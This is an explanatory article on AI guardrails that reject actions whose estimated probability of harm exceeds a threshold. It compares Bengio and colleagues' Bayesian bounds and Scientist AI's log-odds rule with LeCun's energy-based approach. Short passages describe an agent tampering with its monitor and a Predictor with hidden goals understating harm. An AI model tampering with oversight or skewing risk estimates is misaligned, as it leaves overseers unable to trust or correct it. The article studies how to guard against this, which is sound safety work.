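# Why a fixed threshold on the probability of harm needs normalized probabilities, not energy scores

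## What a guardrail with a fixed risk threshold does

An AI guardrail is a check that runs before a system takes an action and either allows or rejects it. In one family of proposed guardrails, software estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm and rejects the action if the estimate is above a fixed threshold. Researchers differ on whether the estimate has to be an actual probability or could be a score that is easier to compute, called an energy.

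Take one action. An AI agent that looks after a hospital's computers proposes to delete a folder of old backups. Its designers have specified a harm event, H, which is a yes-or-no variable: H = 1 if patient records become unrecoverable within a day, H = 0 if they do not. The designers have also picked a number C, say 1%. For an action a in a context x, the rule is

reject a if P(H = 1 | x, a) > C.

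The guardrail blocks the agent from deleting the folder if the estimate is 3% and allows the deletion if it is 0.2%. The decision depends only on the estimate, not on how useful the deletion would be or how risky the alternatives are.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study guardrails of this form in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the research organisation LawZero, explains the motive in a plain-language post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He writes that tests before release are spot checks, and a system that passes them may still be dangerous in conditions the testers never tried. A run-time check evaluates the actual action in its actual context.

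Some current designs for AI agents use similar rules. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) describes an agent that proceeds only if its expected loss is low enough and the probability of a loss above a given size stays within a fixed limit. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile apps, assigns each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and lets the agent execute it if the score is at or below a cut-off. CORA's cut-off is set by calibration rather than chosen in advance.

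### Why designers want an absolute level

C is an absolute threshold, meaning it is the same probability of harm in every context. Safety engineers in older industries use limits of this kind. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) cite the American aviation rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

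Part of the appeal of a fixed threshold is that people can set it before they know which decision it will block. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance guards against motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable and helps an organisation spread its safety effort consistently. They discuss a company's decisions to train or release a model, not single actions. They also caution that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for thresholds to determine these decisions, so thresholds should only inform them.

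An absolute limit also means the same thing in every situation, unlike a relative one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares the two for "shields", which are guardrails for agents that learn by trial and error. Suppose the best available action in some state has a 75% chance of avoiding disaster, and the designer sets the limit at 0.6. An absolute limit blocks every action with less than a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, while a limit relative to the best available action allows chances as low as 45% (0.6 × 0.75). The relative limit is therefore most lenient when the situation is already bad. However, if no action reaches 60%, the absolute limit blocks them all, and somebody has to decide what the agent does then.

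Bengio's group has itself used a relative threshold in later work, measured in log-odds. The log-odds of an event (also called the logit) is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence:

log-odds(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ).

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an output if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a limit κ, compared with giving no answer. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a probability of 1% has log-odds of about −4.6. With κ = 0.7, the guardrail allows an output that roughly doubles the odds of harm, whether that raises the probability from 0.01% to 0.02% or from 10% to 18%. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't hold the system responsible for dangers that exist anyway, but κ alone isn't enough to work out how much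 harm to expect.

### Adding risk up over time

An agent rarely takes just one action, and this is where the choice of C becomes a matter of arithmetic. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game of at most 25 steps, which ends early if one of the agent's choices sets off an explosion. As they work out in a footnote, if every action carried a 10% chance of exploding, the chance of an explosion somewhere in the episode would be

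1 − (1 − 0.1)^25 ≈ 0.93.

A 10% limit on the risk of each decision permits near-certain harm over 25 decisions, even though it might sound tolerable for one. In the simulation, the death rate was high at C = 0.1 even when the guardrail had access to the true harm probabilities, so the problem was the level of the threshold, not poor estimates.

To keep the probability of harm over the whole 25-step episode under 1%, the per-step limit must be about 0.04%, the solution to 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.01. That is about 250 times stricter than the 10% limit. For a thousand steps, the per-step limit falls to about 0.001%.

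There is a shortcut that gives almost the same answer and needs no assumption that the steps are independent. Boole's inequality states that the probability of at least one bad event is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities:

P(harm at some step) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

A designer who sets a total limit of 1% can therefore allow 0.04% for each of the 25 steps and be sure of staying within the limit, provided the estimates are right. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for air and space vehicles based on this inequality. The steps don't have to get equal shares of the risk. The paper gives the example of a racing driver whose chance of hitting a wall must stay below 0.1% over the whole race. A good driver keeps well clear of the wall on the straights and takes the risk at the corners,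 because only there does passing close to the wall save time.

Boole's inequality can overstate the danger, by an amount that depends on how the failures are related. Ono and colleagues find the overstatement trivial for independent steps, where a nominal 1% corresponds to a true risk of about 0.99%. In the worst case, where a failure at any step always comes with a failure at every other, the true risk of a 25-step plan with equal shares is only a twenty-fifth of the budget. Control engineers still allocate risk this way, as in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026). *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) also lets a designer choose what the budget covers, by bounding the probability of a violation per task or per million steps.

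A guardrail that checks actions one at a time does not automatically limit their combined effect. In their 2026 work on relative thresholds, Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the full course of deployment, because many releases that each pass the check could still combine into a large effect. They say that whoever deploys the system has to establish how the small changes add up. They suggest a fixed limit per release as one way to allocate the overall limit.

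### Energies, the Gibbs distribution and the posterior

An energy is a score for how well a set of facts fits together, low if they are compatible and high if they are not. LeCun, Chopra and colleagues (2006), in *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning*, write it E(x, y), where x is what the model observes and y is a possible answer. The model's answer is whichever y has the lowest energy:

y* = argmin E(x, y), taken over all y.

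For the proposed deletion, suppose the model assigns energy 2 to "no harm" and energy 6 to "harm". It then answers "no harm". Energies have no fixed zero, so 102 and 106 would give the same answer. Chen (2026) notes in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* that adding a constant to every energy doesn't change the model's preferences.

The usual way to turn energies into probabilities is the Gibbs distribution, also known as the Boltzmann distribution:

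P(y | x) = exp(−β E(x, y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(−β E(x, y)), summed over all y.

Z is the normalizing constant, or partition function, which makes the probabilities sum to one. With β = 1, the weights in the example are exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for no harm and exp(−6) ≈ 0.0025 for harm. Z is their sum, about 0.138, so the probability of harm is 0.0025 / 0.138, or 1.8%. Adding 100 to both energies would shrink both weights and Z by the same factor, so the probability would stay at 1.8%.

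What matters for a yes-or-no question is thus the energy gap, the energy of "harm" minus the energy of "no harm":

log-odds of harm = −β × (energy gap).

The gap here is 4, so the log-odds are −4, which is again 1.8%.

The inverse temperature β sets how much a one-unit difference in energy changes the probability. With β = 2, the same two energies give a harm probability of 0.03%, and with β = ½ they give 12%. At C = 1%, the guardrail would admit the deletion with β = 2 and reject it with β = ½. The deep learning course notes *Energy-Based Models* describe β as a positive constant that the modeller has to calibrate to fit the model.

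How hard Z is to compute depends on what y ranges over. For "harm or no harm", it is a sum of two terms. If y is an image of what happens next, the sum needs a term for every possible image, and there are more than 10^3000 possible black-and-white images of just 100 by 100 pixels. LeCun and colleagues call the calculation intractable in many practical situations like this and impossible in some. People who say that normalization takes too much computation usually mean this large sum. A guardrail that needs only P(H = 1 | x, a) can, in principle, use the two-term sum.

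Bengio's programme gets its probabilities from a different source. It starts with a set of theories, each a candidate model of the world that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. The posterior is the probability of each theory τ after the data D have come in:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ).

Suppose there are two theories about the backups. On one, another copy exists and deletion carries a 0.1% risk. On the other, this is the only copy and the risk is 20%. They start out equally probable. The agent then finds a log entry that the first theory makes 90% likely and the second only 10% likely, so the posterior becomes 90% to 10%. Averaging the two risks with those weights gives 2.1%, and a guardrail with C = 1% rejects the deletion. A second, independent entry of the same strength would move the posterior to about 98.8% against 1.2% and bring the average down to 0.34%, which passes.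 (Averaging is the simplest option. Bengio and colleagues also derive cautious bounds from the most alarming theories that the data leave plausible.)

### Ranking, normalization and calibration

A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a risk, because ranking, normalization and calibration are separate properties. Scores rank correctly if the more dangerous action always gets the worse score. They are normalized if, for each action, the numbers for "harm" and "no harm" are non-negative and sum to one. They are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that about 1% of the actions given a 1% chance of harm turn out harmful.

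Suppose the hospital's agent has three other proposals, and that someone knows how often each kind of action does harm in the long run.

| Action | True harm rate | Energy gap | P(harm) with β = ½ | P(harm) with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| Install an update | 0.8% | 4.8 | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Move a database | 5% | 2.9 | 19% | 5% |

The energy gaps rank the actions correctly, since a smaller gap means more danger. But a designer can't tell from the gaps of 6.9, 4.8 and 2.9 alone where the 1% threshold falls. With β = ½, the scores are normalized and keep the right order, but they are still badly wrong, and at C = 1% the guardrail rejects all three actions. Setting β = 2 causes a worse error in the opposite direction. The database move gets a harm probability of 0.3%, so the guardrail admits an action that does harm one time in twenty. The scores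 are also calibrated only when β = 1, and the guardrail then admits the restart and the update and rejects the move.

A single value of β corrects this table because the gaps between the energies happen to have the right spacing, which may not be true of energies learned from data. LeCun and colleagues note that whether the resulting numbers are good probability estimates depends on how the energy function was learned, not on the conversion formula. In slides for a tutorial the same year, LeCun (2006) explains that for ranking, training has to produce energies that put the answers in the right order, but for probabilities, the differences between energies "must be just so".

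A model can rank cases well without giving accurate probabilities. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) gives the extreme case of a model that returns slightly less than 0.5 for every harmless example and slightly more for every harmful one. Its ranking is perfect, but its probabilities are about as wrong as a perfect ranking allows. A model can also be calibrated but unable to tell cases apart, for example if it always returns the average rate. Ranking and calibration also differ in practice. In *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026), a model put roughly 82% of comparable pairs of users in the right order but systematically overestimated their chances. *Look Before You Restore* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether an image-repair step will do harm, and warns that a predicted 0.2 "should not be read as a 20% harm rate" because nobody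 had recalibrated it.

Researchers often check only how well a model ranks cases. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) cites a review in which 63% of predictive models had a reported measure of how well they separate cases, and only 36% had one of calibration.

Bengio and Yann LeCun disagree about whether a guardrail needs probabilistic modelling. Bengio and his co-authors want the safety check to use probabilities of harm, which they would derive from a posterior over theories. LeCun has long favoured energies. In the 2006 tutorial, he and colleagues at New York University wrote that probabilistic modelling has serious drawbacks and "should be avoided when the application does not require it". His later architecture for autonomous machines relies on built-in cost terms for safety, which are functions that a planner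 adds to its objective or treats as constraints.

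## The case for thresholds on the probability of harm

Bengio's case for probabilities starts with the fact that nobody knows which model of the world is correct. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. When someone proposes an action, each member gives a probability that it will cause harm.

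The committee could report the average. Suppose nine members put the risk at 0.1% and one puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, so if that one member is correct, the true risk is about ten times what the committee reports. The committee could instead report the highest figure, which is always an upper bound on the true risk because the correct member sits on the committee. But then one alarmist with a false theory can block every action.

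A theory that predicts a high probability of harm should count for less when the data contradict it, and the posterior measures how much less. The theorems that Bengio and colleagues published in revised form at a 2025 conference on uncertainty in AI address how to discount such theories without also discounting the correct one. They assume that someone has specified the harm event, possibly in ordinary language. Developers don't have to write a formal safety rule, but they need data that carry information about harm, and the paper leaves the source of such data to future work.

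### Independent data

In the easiest case, every observation is drawn independently from the same distribution. The theories form a list, possibly infinite, that includes the true theory, τ*. If the prior gives τ* a probability above zero, the posterior probability of τ* tends to 1 as observations accumulate.

This happens because the true theory gains on each rival τ, on average, with every observation:

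average change in log( P(τ* | D) / P(τ | D) ) = D_KL(τ* ‖ τ).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two theories' predictions of the data differ. It is positive whenever those predictions differ. Suppose the true theory gives a 90% chance that a nightly log contains a certain entry, and a rival gives 10%. The divergence is then 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, so a typical night multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by e^1.76, or about 5.8.

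Eventually the true theory has a higher posterior than any rival and keeps its lead for good. Proposition 3.3 relies on this lead. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm under that theory, picks the theory τ̃ with the largest product, and uses the harm probability under τ̃ as its estimate. Once the true theory leads,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D),

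where x now includes both the context and the proposed action. The proof is short. The product for τ̃ is at least as large as the product for τ*. If τ̃ is a different theory, its posterior is smaller, so its harm probability can't be smaller too.

The bound holds only after enough data, and nobody can tell when there is enough. Suppose that early on, the true theory has a posterior of 2% and gives a risk of 20%, while a false theory has a posterior of 98% and gives a risk of 0.5%. The products of posterior and risk are 0.40% and 0.49%. The guardrail therefore picks the false theory and reports a risk of 0.5%, a fortieth of the true risk.

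### Three theories about the backups

The hospital's agent again proposes to delete the folder of old backups, and the threshold C is 1%. This time there are three theories. They had equal prior probabilities, and the data have since changed these to the posterior probabilities below.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk of deletion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A current copy exists elsewhere | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
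| A copy exists but may take over a day to restore | 8% | 2% | 0.16% |
| This is the only copy | 2% | 20% | 0.40% |

The average risk is the sum of the products, 0.65%, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the deletion. The rule in Proposition 3.3 picks the only-copy theory because it has the largest product. This gives an estimate of 20%, which leads the guardrail to reject the deletion.

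Both answers have some merit. If the posterior weights are accurate, about 0.65% of deletions that look like this one will end in harm, and C is meant to limit that kind of frequency. But the weights depend on the choice of prior. The cautious estimate is less sensitive to that choice, because it requires the true theory to have some prior weight but doesn't require all the weights to be right.

The cautious rule also shows why this approach needs more than a ranking of actions. Taking the highest estimate across theories only makes sense if all the theories express harm on the same scale. The posterior's normalizing constant doesn't affect which product is largest, but the number the guardrail then compares with C has to be a probability of harm.

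### When the agent's actions shape the data

An agent that deletes files and restarts servers changes what it will observe next, so its observations aren't independent. The true theory may then never have the highest posterior probability. If two theories assign the same probability to every observation from some point on, the ratio of their posteriors stops changing, whichever of them is true.

Bengio and colleagues can still show that the true theory is unlikely ever to look very implausible. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If three theories start out equally probable and δ = 5%, the true one has at least a 95% chance of never falling below about 1.67%.

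The paper explains the proof by comparing the inverse of the true theory's posterior to the price of a share. It shows that this price never rises on average, whatever has happened so far. If the price had more than a δ chance of reaching 1/δ times its starting value, an investor could buy the share, wait for that rise and sell at an expected profit, which is impossible when the price doesn't rise on average. No stronger guarantee of this kind is available in general, because a single misleading observation that has probability δ under the true theory and probability 1 under a rival can reduce the true theory's posterior to about δ times its prior. If the two theories agree about everything afterwards, the posterior stays there.

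Proposition 4.3 turns this into a bound on harm. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

P(H = 1 | τ*) ≤ the largest value of P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | τ), divided by δ × P(τ*).

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound, and the backup example shows why. The prior of the true theory is 1/3 and δ is 5%, so dividing by δ × P(τ*) means multiplying by 60. The largest product was 0.40%, which gives a bound of 24%. If more data rule out the two worrying theories, the largest product falls to 0.1% and the bound to 6%. A guardrail with C = 1% then still rejects a deletion, even though the risk is 0.1% under the only remaining theory. With a thousand equally probable theories, the multiplier is 20,000 and the bound is often above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability at all.

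Proposition 4.5 gives a more useful result by dropping implausible theories before taking the maximum. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α (the plausibility cut-off) of the total posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail's estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step and for every action.

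For the backups, the result depends heavily on α:

| α | Theories kept | Estimate | Decision at C = 1% | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Current copy | 0.1% | Allow | 70% |
| 0.05 | Current copy, slow copy | 2% | Reject | 85% |
| 0.01 | All three | 20% | Reject | 97% |

At α = 0.05, for example, the guardrail keeps the slow-copy theory because 8% is more than 0.05 × 98%, and drops the only-copy theory because 2% is less than 0.05 × 100%. The last column is 1 − α/P(τ*), a lower bound on the probability that the guardrail keeps the true theory at every step.

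Because this confidence covers the whole run, a designer counts its chance of failure, δ, only once. By Boole's inequality, the probability of harm over n admitted actions is at most δ + nC. With 25 actions, C = 0.04% and α = 0.01, this bound is about 3% + 1% = 4%. Most of it comes from δ, the chance that the data are misleading, so a stricter C would lower the bound by at most 1 percentage point.

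### The price of caution

A list of three theories is unrealistically short. With a thousand equally probable theories, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.00005, so a theory with a posterior of one in 20,000 can be enough to block an action. Richer lists require an even smaller α. Under a prior that halves with every extra bit in a theory's description, a true theory 100 bits long starts with a probability of about one in 10^30. With α below that, any theory that predicts harm stays on the list unless the data have almost completely ruled it out. The designer also has to guess how small the true theory's prior might be, since nobody knows which theory is true.

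Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful. One remedy they suggest is having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent. In their simulated game, a very low α made the guardrail reject almost everything.

However, a cautious guardrail can stop an agent from tampering with its monitor in a case where averaging may not. Suppose one theory has H = 1 when harm occurs, and another has H = 1 when the monitoring system *records* harm. The two theories make identical predictions as long as the monitor works, so no amount of data from a working monitor can distinguish them. Their predictions differ only if the agent tampers with the monitor. If the recording theory started out 200 times as probable, an average over the two would put the probability of harm from tampering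 below 0.5%, even if harm is certain under the other theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories and uses the higher estimate, so it can block the first attempt.

### The assumption about the true theory

All these results require the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example where it isn't. A coin is fair, but the prior gives all its weight to two false theories, say that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. The posterior then swings between near-certainty in one theory and the other infinitely often. A guardrail built on this posterior would repeatedly assign near-certainty to a false theory, however much data it had.

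When the data are independent and the true theory is missing from the candidates, the posterior still concentrates on the theories with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That isn't very reassuring for a guardrail, because rare disasters contribute little to the divergence. A theory can predict ordinary days at the hospital almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about a rare disaster.

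*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, describes a pattern in formal safety arguments in which the condition for the guarantee already excludes the dangerous case. The criticism has some force here, because if none of the theories on the list includes the real hazard, the highest estimate can be far too low. But Bengio and colleagues state the condition openly and hope to relax it. They suggest working with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

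A forum post about the work of Bengio and colleagues describes the aim as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. It also acknowledges that obtaining the harm estimates probably requires solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to report what it has actually learned).

Bengio sees a practical advantage in this approach because extra computing power could tighten the safety bounds, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios danger grows as AI becomes more powerful. With more computation, estimates of the posterior can converge to the exact posterior without unlimited data. But bringing the posterior itself closer to the truth still takes informative data and a prior that includes the truth.

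### The Scientist AI proposal

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and a larger group of co-authors proposed Scientist AI, a system that could supply these probabilities. It is meant to explain the world from observations without taking actions to change it. The proposed design has a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions, and both represent their uncertainty explicitly. Bengio and his co-authors suggest using it to help human researchers, to act as a guardrail for AI agents, and to help build more capable AI more safely.

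In the 2026 version, the central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the statement is that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, and the output is 0.05. Bengio explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the training objective is lowest for the Bayesian predictor, meaning the one that fits the data and has a short description.

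Two features of the training are supposed to keep the Predictor honest. First, its dataset distinguishes facts, such as direct measurements and proven theorems, from records of people's claims, so the Predictor can learn from a false claim without treating it as true. Second, training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then throws the match to make the prediction come true. In a guardrail, a predictor with an incentive for the action to go ahead could underestimate the harm.

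The harm event is a statement like any other, so the guardrail can query the Predictor for its probability in the same way as for rain. As with the earlier assumption about the true theory, Bengio and colleagues require that the system can express at least one correct causal model, and they give every model a prior above zero. They consider the first requirement plausible because the models can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

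The 2026 design departs from the earlier theorems in two ways. It measures safety against the posterior instead of the true risk, and whether the data are enough to reveal the relevant hazards is treated as a separate question. The guardrail also uses the posterior probability of harm, which averages over causal models, instead of the probability under the most alarming plausible model. For the backup deletion, the guardrail would use 0.65% instead of 20%. Designers are supposed to allow for estimation error by choosing a conservative threshold.

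### A limit on the rise in log-odds

The 2026 guardrail applies the relative threshold κ. When the Predictor has an answer q ready, the surrounding software asks it how probable harm is with and without the release. Definition 5.9 then gives the rise in log-odds, counting any fall as zero:

rise = max( 0, log-odds of H if the system releases q − log-odds of H if it abstains ).

Under Definition 5.11, the system withholds the answer if the rise reaches κ. (The authors write α for this threshold, but it has nothing to do with the plausibility cut-off of 2024.)

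Both probabilities describe interventions, so they measure what releasing q would cause, not what q reveals about the world. A forecast of a severe flu season is evidence that people will fall ill, but publishing it doesn't make them ill, so the forecast shouldn't count as harmful.

LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the guardrail puts the chance of harm from releasing that figure at 30%. LawZero calls 30% clearly too high, and the system withholds the answer. Under a relative rule, the decision would also depend on the risk of harm if the system abstains. With a threshold of κ = ln 10 (about 2.30) on the rise in log-odds, the system would withhold the answer if the risk under abstention were 1%, a rise of 3.75, but release it if that risk were 5%,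 a rise of 2.10.

### What a relative threshold permits

A limit of κ = ln 10 lets the odds of harm grow by any factor below ten. Writing b for the baseline, which is the probability of harm if the system abstains, the highest permitted probability is just under

10b / (1 + 9b).

| Risk if the system abstains | Upper limit on the risk with κ = ln 10 |
|---|---|
| One in a million | One in 100,000 |
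| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 9.2% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% |

For rare harms, the rule permits almost a tenfold increase in probability, which still adds only a tiny amount of risk. At a baseline of 20%, the same rule allows one output to raise the probability by up to 51 percentage points. The largest possible increase is about 52 points, at a baseline of 24%.

Neither type of threshold is always stricter. An output that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000 passes an absolute threshold of C = 1% but fails the relative one, because it multiplies the odds by about a hundred. An output that raises the risk from 20% to 60% fails the absolute threshold but passes the relative one, because it multiplies the odds by only six.

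The rule is relative so that it counts only the harm that the system adds. Suppose there is a 20% chance that ransomware will destroy the hospital's records today, whatever the agent does. A guardrail that applies C = 1% to the total probability of harm would block every action, including printing a letter. The relative rule would allow the letter because printing it doesn't raise the probability of harm. More generally, the framework needs no assumption about how likely the harm is in the background, and if the system's outputs can't affect the harm at all, the measured risk is zero (Remark 5.16).

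Subtracting one of the two probabilities from the other would also remove background risk, but log-odds respond much more strongly to changes in rare harms. An increase from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds about 0.01 percentage points to the probability and 4.6 to the log-odds. This matters for catastrophes, whose baseline probability ought to be very low.

The guardrail loses that sensitivity at very small probabilities. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Definition 5.13 clips every probability to between ε and 1 − ε before the calculation. If ε is one in a million, the guardrail can't detect a thousandfold rise in risk from one in a billion to one in a million. The designer therefore has to set ε well below the smallest risk that matters.

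### Abstaining as the safe option

The comparison makes sense only if abstaining is reasonably safe. In Remark 5.10, Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the conservative choice and that nothing further happens as a result. They write that if abstaining carries its own risks, the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a conservative default action.

Suppose the hospital's agent is halfway through moving the patient database, and stopping now would carry a 20% risk of losing records. The agent proposes a quick repair with a 60% risk. Compared with stopping, the repair multiplies the odds of harm by six, so κ = ln 10 permits it. An absolute threshold of 1% blocks the repair, but the agent then stops halfway and incurs the 20% risk. Neither rule by itself leads the agent to the better option, which might be to undo the move at a risk of 0.5%.

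If the designers make undoing the move the default, the baseline probability of harm becomes 0.5%, and κ = ln 10 permits only actions with a probability of harm of at most 4.8%, which rules out the repair. So for an agent, the choice of default can matter as much as the choice of κ, and a dangerous default makes the guardrail more permissive.

### Limits over a whole deployment

The baseline can also drift, because the context for each decision may include the system's earlier outputs. If those have already made harm more likely, the next comparison starts from a higher probability. Six outputs that each multiply the odds of harm by just under ten would all pass, but together they could raise the probability of harm from one in a million to almost 50%.

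The separate limit for the whole deployment addresses this by using a fixed baseline. Definition 5.15 compares the log-odds of harm under the whole guarded deployment with the log-odds if the system had never answered anything. A Predictor is "dangerous" if the rise exceeds the deployment limit. The six outputs above together raise the log-odds by almost 13.8, which would be far over a limit of ln 10 (about 2.3).

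The main theorem of the 2026 paper concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The paper groups randomly initialized Predictors by their distance from the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C_bad (unrelated to the threshold C) is the largest factor by which training can increase such a share. The paper argues that R_shell should be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated underestimates of risk. In its example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, so the guardrail has to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors make each error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 10^−20,000.

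Bengio and colleagues stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The illustration is optimistic, though, because a Predictor that underestimates one kind of psychological harm in general would make most of those errors together. The share of such Predictors could be much closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues also accept that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly in practice. Adversarial testing could show that R_shell is too large but can't prove that it is small.

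The theorem covers hidden goals in the Predictor but not ordinary mistakes. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, a LawZero director calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution" for guardrails on frontier systems. According to the same announcement, the formal argument does not cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor. If a guardrail uses a fixed threshold, a single underestimate of the probability of harm can let a harmful action through. The 2024 bounds address one source of such mistakes, uncertainty about which theory is true, by taking into account the theories that predict a high probability of harm, whose predictions the 2026 guardrail dilutes by averaging.

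### Getting an absolute threshold back

A designer who knows the baseline can convert a relative threshold into an absolute one. Keeping the probability of harm below C is the same as keeping the rise in log-odds below

κ(b) = log-odds(C) − log-odds(b).

For C = 1% and a baseline of one in a million, κ(b) is 9.2, so the odds of harm may grow by a factor of about 10,000. At a baseline of 0.5%, κ(b) is 0.7, so the odds may only double. The permitted factor shrinks as the baseline rises, whereas a constant κ permits the same factor at every baseline.

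At a baseline of 2%, κ(b) is negative, so an absolute threshold of 1% would admit only outputs that lower the risk to 1% or less. The 2026 formula can't express this rule because it replaces every reduction in risk with zero. A designer who wants the rule here has to leave out that replacement.

Knowing an upper limit on the baseline may be enough. If the baseline is at most 0.1%, κ = ln 10 keeps the probability of harm after any single release below about 1%. Without such a limit, no fixed κ above zero can guarantee a fixed C.

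In the 2026 design, the baseline is easy to obtain because the Predictor estimates both probabilities before the software takes the difference. The software could compare the probability of harm after release with C directly, or apply both limits. But the absolute check needs more accurate estimates. If the Predictor understates the odds of harm by a factor of five both with and without the release, the error cancels in the rise, and the relative rule gives the right decision. The error doesn't cancel in the comparison with C, so an action with a true risk of almost 5% would pass a threshold of 1%.

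## The case for energies and built-in cost terms

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, starts his case for energies by noting that a machine often needs only the best answer, not the probability of every answer. His lecture slides *Energy-Based Models* give the example of a robot that must turn left or right at an obstacle. The robot has little use for a probability distribution over steering angles, because it can only steer one way.

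Suppose the robot's model gives turning left an energy of 3 and turning right an energy of 1. The robot turns right, because that has the lower energy. With β = 1, the Gibbs distribution gives turning right a probability of 88% and turning left 12%, so the robot still turns right. Taking the logarithm of the Gibbs formula shows why the two methods always agree:

−log P(y | x) = β E(x, y) + log Z(x).

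Z depends on the situation x but not on the answer y, so log Z shifts the log-probability of every answer by the same amount. The answer with the lowest energy is therefore the most probable, and the robot can find it without computing Z.

This works for candidate answers to a single question, but "Will turning left do harm?" and "Will turning right do harm?" are separate questions, each with its own Z. The robot in the example also must turn one way or the other, whereas a guardrail can reject both turns, so it must check whether the better one is good enough.

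### The price of normalizing

LeCun also objects to the computation that normalizing takes. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation in the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that a model can easily give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. But nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail in that frame is impossible to predict anyway.

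Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, make the same point about the next hundred words of a text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^470 possible continuations. Language models avoid summing over all of them by normalizing over one word at a time and multiplying the results. Dawid and LeCun warn that normalizing each step separately can distort the scores, a problem known as label bias. For example, if only one continuation is possible at some step, it gets a probability of 1 however badly it fits the evidence.

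Some energies can't be normalized. For example, if the energy never rises above 10, every answer has a weight of at least exp(−10) (with β = 1), and over an infinite range of answers the weights add up to infinity. Anyone who wants probabilities has to rule out or modify such energies, so LeCun and colleagues count the freedom to use them as an advantage of the energy-based approach.

Normalization also makes training harder. The standard way to train a probabilistic model pushes up the energy of every wrong answer, even those that the system's search would never reach, which LeCun and colleagues consider potentially wasteful. A cheaper alternative is the hinge loss:

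loss = max( 0, m + E(correct answer) − E(best wrong answer) ).

The best wrong answer is the one with the lowest energy, and m is a margin. If m is 1, training stops changing the energies once the correct answer's energy is at least one unit below that of every wrong answer.

The computation needed for normalization hardly matters for a guardrail that only has to normalize over "harm or no harm". LeCun and colleagues themselves say that energy-based training is more efficient unless the normalizing constant Z takes very little computation. The argument for energies is stronger if the system has to predict an action's consequences before it can judge the harm.

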